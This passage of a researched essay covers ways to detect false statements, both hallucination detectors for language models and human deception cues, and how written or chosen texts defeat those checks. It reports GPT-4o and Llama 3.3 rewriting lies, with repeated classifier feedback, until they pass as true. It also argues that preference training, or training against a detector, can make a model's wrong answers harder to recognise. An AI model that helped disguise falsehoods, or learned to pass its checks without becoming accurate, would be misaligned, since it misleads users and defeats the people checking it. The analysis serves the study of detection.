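*p*-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration questions).

If 3 of 199 calibration questions score at least as high as the new question, the new question's *p*-value is 4/200, or 0.02. With two scores per question and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the method flags the question if either *p*-value is at most 0.033 or both are at most 0.067. These thresholds ignore a small safety margin.

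A content cue could be one of the scores. But the limit covers only false alarms and does not guarantee that the method will catch many errors. The limit also depends on new questions resembling the calibration set. If 900 of 1,000 questions are safe, a 10% limit still permits 90 false alarms.

### Token probabilities

Low token probabilities can indicate that a model lacked the fact. The usual score is the average log probability of all the tokens in the answer. Computing it requires access to the token probabilities, but not asking the question more than once.

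Zhang and colleagues tested this score on answers from a small RedPajama model, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A single cut-off classified 76% and 64% of answers correctly on two sets of questions that the model had to answer from memory, and 70% when it took the answer from a passage. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the 76% result corresponds to a *d* of 1.43. At that accuracy, if 10% of answers were wrong, about 26% of flags would be right.

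The probability a model gives an answer is an imperfect guide to whether the answer is true. A model can give a false answer high probability. It can also split its probability among several wordings of a true answer, which makes each wording look doubtful. Semantic entropy avoids the second error by adding up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing.

### Internal states

Detectors can also use the calculations behind an answer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing long lists of numbers to the next. Alansari and colleagues measured how much those numbers changed from layer to layer, along with changes in attention, the weight the model gives to each earlier token. They trained a small classifier on these measurements and on features of the token probabilities. The method needs only one answer to each question, but it requires access to the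 model's internals, which ordinary chatbot users do not have.

The classifier's performance depended heavily on the model. On English questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUC was 0.83 for Aya but at most 0.72 for the other five models. The lowest AUC was 0.57, for Phi-4-mini on a set of Arabic questions. These results correspond to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.25 to 1.3. At the low end, the classifier does worse than human raters counting details in human lies, even though it has full access to the model.

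Such results are also less stable than they look, because each test set had only about 200 questions. Srinivas and colleagues' AUC of over 0.9 came from the easier task of telling real names from made-up ones.

### Checking claims against sources

The most direct method is to split the answer into claims, find evidence for each, and decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't cover it. A fixture list would have shown that the West Ham match the police reported never took place.

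This method fails when the source is wrong or doesn't address the claim. A person or program must also find the right source, which may be most of the work for an obscure claim. Automatic checkers make errors even when given the source, and Itkin's checker made more errors on a collection it wasn't trained on.

Evaluators already check current models' output against sources when they grade it. In a benchmark of legal work, Artificial Analysis compares each document a model drafts with the case materials and gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

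| Method | What it needs | What it misses | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges in factual answers | The text | Confident errors | AUC 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | The model, to ask again | Errors that the model repeats | Varies widely with model and questions |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the model | Confident errors | 64% to 76% accuracy |
| Internal states | The model's internals | Errors unlike those in its training set | AUC 0.57 to 0.83 |
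| Automatic source checking | A reliable source | Errors in the source, and claims it doesn't cover | AUC 0.84, or 0.63 to 0.74 on a new collection |

The rows come from different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. Nearly all the models tested are much less capable than those of late 2026, and stronger models may make errors that are harder or easier to detect. The requirements and blind spots should change less than the results in the rows.

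### What a cue adds to these methods

A cue that works by itself can still add nothing to a better signal. A researcher can test this by training one detector on the better signal alone and another on both, then comparing the two detectors on new answers.

The likely gain is easy to estimate. If two signals have normally distributed scores and are independent within the true and the false answers, the best combination has

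*d* = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²).

Adding a cue with a *d* of 0.55 to token probabilities with a *d* of 1.43 gives a combined *d* of 1.53 and raises accuracy from 76.2% to 77.8%. A cue with a *d* of 0.11 would add about a tenth of a percentage point to accuracy.

The gain shrinks if both signals respond to the same thing. A correlation of about 0.38 between the scores within each group would eliminate the gain. The signals might well overlap when the cue is hedging, because a model that is unsure of a fact may both hedge and spread its probability over many tokens.

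Zhang and colleagues' word-frequency counts produced small gains on two sets of questions, which fits this estimate. The much larger gain on the third set came partly from a weak comparison, because a plain cut-off on the probabilities did five points better than the decision tree. The remaining nine-point gain is uncertain because the cut-off's accuracy varied by about 13 points between runs.

Small gains in accuracy can matter more when a reader uses the scores to decide which claims to check first. In the next table's example, 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and the reader has time to look up 100 claims.

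| How the reader chooses what to check | False claims found |
|---|---|
| At random | 10 |
| By a cue with *d* = 0.11 | 12 |
| By a cue with *d* = 0.55 | 21 |
| By token probabilities with *d* = 1.43 | 45 |
| By token probabilities and an independent cue with *d* = 0.55 | 48 |

A cue with a *d* of 0.55 would double the number of false claims found by a reader who had only the text, but would add only three to the 45 found using token probabilities. Nobody has shown that a wording cue reaches 0.55 on one model's factual answers. Hedging has an AUC of 0.56, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2.

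A researcher would need nearly 3,000 new answers to detect even the larger of these gains, 1.6 percentage points, with 80% power. This assumes that the two detectors disagree on about 9% of answers, since only those answers help show which detector is better.

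## What happens when texts are written or chosen to pass the test

A cue that works on ordinary texts can stop working once people write or choose texts to suit it. A liar can learn what raters look for. Someone with a chatbot can have it rewrite a false story, or ask for several drafts and keep the most convincing one.

### Liars who know the criteria

The CBCA criteria are public, so anyone can study them before an interview. In *The effect of informing liars about Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000) asked 45 people to describe a video. One group had watched it. The other two knew only roughly what it contained and pretended to have watched it, and one of these groups learned about CBCA first. The informed liars scored about as high as the truth tellers and higher than the uninformed liars, and a British CBCA expert judged most of the informed liars truthful.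 But with about 15 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so the informed liars may still have scored moderately lower than the truth tellers.

Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues interviewed 180 children and students in a larger experiment, reported in *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*. The truth tellers had played Connect 4 while a visitor came in and wiped some formulas off a blackboard. The liars had to pretend this had happened. Everyone heard that detail makes a story more believable, and about half also learned several CBCA criteria and rehearsed their story.

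Truth tellers outscored liars on CBCA by a *d* of about 0.49 without the extra coaching, but with it the gap fell to about 0.19 and was no longer significant. The researchers coached truth tellers as well, and liars did not gain significantly more than they did, so the drop could be chance. The scoring also made most criteria easy to meet, because a statement usually earned a full point if a feature appeared once. One "I can't remember" counted as much as several. Children aged six to eight did not improve, but they had learned only three criteria in less than ten minutes.

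The gap in Reality Monitoring (RM) scores also narrowed, from about 1.4 to 0.7, but remained significant. This is weak evidence that RM holds up against coaching, since the participants had learned the CBCA criteria and not the RM ones.

Coaching may work partly by correcting liars' ideas about what sounds honest. In the survey by Maier and colleagues, respondents gave unusual details, superfluous details and spontaneous corrections average ratings between −0.9 and −1.0, on a scale from −2 (greatly weakens a lie) to +2 (greatly strengthens it). Once liars learn that raters treat these features as signs of honesty, they have less reason to avoid them. Spontaneous corrections are easier to fake than unusual details because they take almost no imagination.

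Such opinions also depend on what the lie is about. Participants in an earlier German study about a false rape accusation considered self-criticism and forgiveness of the accused harmful, although both seemed helpful in an excuse for lateness.

### Clues that did not help

Some features may be harder to add on request. For *Detecting Fictitious Consumer Reviews*, Kronrod, Lee and Gordeliy (2017) had 1,190 people write hotel reviews. One group described a real stay and five groups invented one. Four of those five first read a clue about how fake reviews differ from real ones, such as that the fake ones contain fewer unusual words.

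| Feature | Real reviews | Invented, no clue | Invented, with a clue about the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness score | 56.0 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Rare words | 14.5% | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| Verbs in the past tense | 54.0% | 52.7% | 50.1% |

The clues barely changed concreteness or the share of rare words. Writers who learned that fakes contain less past tense used even less of it. Those who read that fakes contain few first-person pronouns used more of them, but the real reviews here had fewer than the invented ones, so following this clue made a fake less realistic.

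Kronrod and colleagues argue that concrete and unusual words come from memories of a particular stay, which a liar doesn't have. But their measures exaggerate the difference between real and invented reviews. The concreteness score is a sum over all the nouns in a review, so it rises with length, and real reviews averaged 132 words compared with 123 for invented ones. Per word, the real reviews' lead shrinks from 11% to about 4%. A word counted as rare if it seldom appeared in the whole collection, most of which was invented, so words typical of invented reviews were more likely to count as common.

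The writers also had only one short hint, with no rehearsal or feedback. The result shows that a hint is not enough, but practice might have been.

Clues did not make readers more accurate either. In a second experiment, 328 people sorted 30 real and 30 invented reviews. Those given a clue were more suspicious of both kinds, so they caught an average of 11.8 fakes, compared with 10.5 for those without one, but recognised only 19.0 real reviews, compared with 20.2.

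### Warning people about checks

Telling people about the test can also help the investigator. In *The verifiability approach*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) collected statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who hadn't. They told half of the writers that someone would examine whether the details could be checked. The warning led truth tellers, but not liars, to give more checkable details.

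*The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) repeated the part of this experiment that included the warning, with 72 people in Amsterdam. Truth tellers again gave more checkable details than liars, but the effect was less than half as large (*d* = 0.49, compared with 1.14). The total number of details separated the groups better (*d* = 0.80). Because everyone received the warning, the replication supports the difference between liars and truth tellers but doesn't show whether the warning increased it.

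The warning relies on a liar's fear of being caught, so it should work less well on liars who doubt that anyone will check what they say. Investigators may have to check some of the details to keep the warning credible.

### Language models as rewriters

Liars can now have a language model rewrite their stories. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) used 505 stories from Hippocorpus, the collection of recalled and imagined stories. They had GPT-4o rewrite the invented stories in two ways and left the true ones unchanged. One set of rewrites was meant to convince people who rated only how detailed a story was, and the other to get past a simple program that classified stories by their words and short phrases.

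| Judge | Original stories | Rewrites meant for people | Rewrites meant for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rating detail (*d*) | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| Word-based program (accuracy) | 64% | 63% | 51% |

Each judge's accuracy fell to chance on the rewrites meant to convince it, but stayed about the same on the others. Using two different judges might therefore offer some protection, though Kleinberg and colleagues did not test rewrites meant to convince both at once.

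The human judges' accuracy had little room to fall, because their detail ratings had an AUC of only 0.58 on the original stories, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 for the Amsterdam alibis. In a first experiment, other readers who judged truthfulness directly rated one set of rewritten lies as more truthful than the true stories (*d* = −0.25).

Rewriting also made the false stories easier to spot by their length. The true stories were already longer than the invented ones (*d* = 0.37), and the difference grew to 0.83 for the rewrites meant for people and 0.96 for those meant for the program. A word count would probably have separated these stories better than either judge did. But the difference grew because GPT-4o shortened the stories when rewriting them, which another model might not do.

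Pfründer and colleagues had people and Llama 3.3, an open model, rewrite lies to pass as true and truths to pass as lies. Their classifier, trained on Hippocorpus, classified each rewrite. They used only stories that it had originally classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. The rewriters had up to ten tries per story and received the classifier's result after each one.

| Result | People | Llama 3.3 |
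|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that passed as lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People succeeded about half the time with both lies and truths, while the model succeeded with nearly all the lies and almost none of the truths. The model's rewrites also kept to the original stories. Independent raters thought these rewrites followed from a summary of the events as realistically as the originals did, but the researchers had to discard the 70 human rewrites that fitted worst.

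The repeated tries and feedback probably explain much of the model's success. On the first try, 53.8% of its rewritten lies passed. In Kleinberg's first experiment, each lie was rewritten once, without feedback, and a similar classifier still caught 65% to 77% of the rewrites, compared with 80% of the originals. A detector is therefore much easier to fool when a liar can test lies against it repeatedly.

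### What the asymmetry suggests about model prose

The model's paraphrases made lies look more truthful even when its instructions didn't mention deception. Pfründer and colleagues had it paraphrase each story once, and the classifier then judged 35.4% of the lies to be true but only 0.8% of the truths to be lies.

Paraphrasing itself seems to have pushed the stories towards "truthful". The classifier's confidence fell by an average of 32 percentage points for paraphrased lies and by only one point for paraphrased truths. Part of such a change could be a statistical effect, because the researchers had chosen stories with extreme scores, which tend to move back towards the middle when anything about a text changes. But that effect should have lowered confidence for truths as well as lies.

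Word counts show the same one-sided pattern. People raised a combined score for RM words when they wanted a lie to sound true, and lowered it when they wanted a truth to sound false. In both cases, the model raised the score and used fewer words about thinking, whereas people used more words about thinking to make a truth sound false.

This suggests that a model's usual prose already has features that such classifiers associate with real experience. If so, a confabulated story could score as truthful without anyone trying to evade detection. Asking a chatbot only to tidy up a statement could also make it look more truthful. However, the evidence comes from one model rewriting human stories and one classifier trained on human writing. A story that a model writes from scratch might score differently.

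Pfründer and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and honest leaves them without a good grasp of deceptive wording. They did not test this. A test would require comparing a model with and without that training.

The classifier labelled only 46% of the model's rewrites correctly, but it could still rank many of them correctly, with an AUC of 0.77, down from 0.86 before any rewriting. Many lies now scored above the cut-off but still below most of the truths, so a higher cut-off could recover some of the lost accuracy. After people's rewrites, the AUC was only 0.59 because people had also made truths look false, which no new cut-off could correct.

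### Keeping the better of two drafts

Texts can come to match a cue without anyone trying to evade detection. Someone who asks a chatbot for two versions of an answer and keeps the more convincing one may sincerely believe it is true, but the choice can still have a large effect on a detector.

Take a cue with a *d* of 0.55 and a fixed cut-off midway between the averages for true and false texts. It flags 61% of false texts and 39% of true ones. Now suppose that the writer always produces two drafts and keeps the one that scores as more truthful. The cue flags the surviving draft only if both drafts fall below the cut-off. If their scores are independent, the chance of that is the original chance squared:

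false texts: 0.608² = 0.37

true texts: 0.392² = 0.15

| Texts selected in this way | False texts flagged | True texts flagged | Accuracy with equal numbers of each | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 39% | 61% | 0.65 |
| True and false | 37% | 15% | 61% | 0.68 |
| Only false | 37% | 39% | 49% | 0.50 |

When the writer selects both kinds of text, accuracy stays the same, but the cue produces fewer false alarms and misses more false texts. If 10% of texts are false, the share of flagged texts that are false rises from 15% to 21%, but the cue misses 63 of every 100 false texts instead of 39.

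When the writer keeps the more truthful-looking of two drafts for false texts only, the cue does no better than chance. The higher of two independent scores averages 0.56 standard deviations above a single score, which cancels the original gap of 0.55. Choosing from five drafts would raise the average by 1.16 standard deviations, so false texts would usually look more truthful than true ones.

Real drafts tend to resemble each other, which weakens the effect of selection. If the scores of two drafts have a correlation of 0.5, selection lowers the share flagged to 45% of false texts and 23% of true ones.

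One-sided selection could occur with people, since a liar may try several versions of a story while an honest witness writes only one. It could also occur with a chatbot, even if the user treats every answer the same way. If the model has the fact, its drafts may be nearly identical, so choosing among them changes little. If it lacks the fact, the drafts may differ more, as DeepSeek's three birthdays did. Choosing the most convincing draft would then improve the scores of false answers more than those of true ones. The drafts would have to differ on the cue as well as in their facts, however, since three invented dates can be equally specific.

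### Selection for what people like

People usually choose a text because they like it, without calculating a cue score. The effect on a cue then depends on how closely liking is related to it. If the two correlate at 0.3, choosing the better-liked of two independent drafts raises the average cue score by 0.3 × 0.56, or about 0.17 standard deviations. If only false texts are chosen this way, a *d* of 0.55 falls to about 0.38.

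*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) shows how someone choosing texts can exploit readers' habits. Across six experiments, 4,600 people judged whether a person or a model had written the online profiles of job seekers, daters and holiday hosts. In the three main experiments, they were right only 50% to 52% of the time. They tended to treat first-person words and family topics as signs of a human author, although neither distinguished human profiles from machine-written ones.

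Jakesch and colleagues then trained programs to predict these judgments. The predictions were right only about 58% of the time. But when the researchers used the programs to pick machine-written profiles likely to seem human, readers judged the chosen ones human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for other machine-written profiles and 51.7% for profiles by real people.

The experiments show that even a weak prediction of readers' reactions can produce text that readers trust more than genuine human writing. They concerned authorship, so they don't show that selection makes false statements more believable. Some of the features readers preferred had no connection with authorship, so selecting for them could mislead readers without affecting a detector that used other features.

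### Preference training

Developers apply a similar selection when they train chatbots on human preferences. Raters compare answers to the same question, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This training has a wider effect than keeping one draft, because it changes how the model answers from then on.

Raters who cannot check two answers may prefer the one that sounds more confident or contains more detail. Rewarding the model for satisfying that preference would make its wrong answers harder to recognise by their wording, even if nobody wanted it to mislead. Such a preference is plausible because participants working with an AI partner accepted fewer of its wrong turns when it hedged. However, accepting a statement in a joint task is different from choosing the better of two answers, and raters who know the subject may well prefer the correct one.

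Training could also affect different cues differently. Some of the factuality rewards described earlier led models to add claims, while others led to one-word answers or refusals. Those rewards came from automatic checks rather than human preferences, but they show that rewarding good answers does not always produce detailed ones.

Researchers could measure the effect of preference training by asking a model the same questions before and after training and counting details and hedges separately in right and wrong answers. If both kinds of answer changed by the same amount, the old cut-off would fail, but a new one could restore the cue's accuracy. An overall rise in confidence would therefore not be enough to show that the cue had become less useful. If wrong answers gained more confidence or detail than right ones, the cue would become weaker and could eventually reverse, with wrong answers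 sounding more confident or detailed than right ones.

A model trained directly against a detector may learn to pass it without becoming more accurate.
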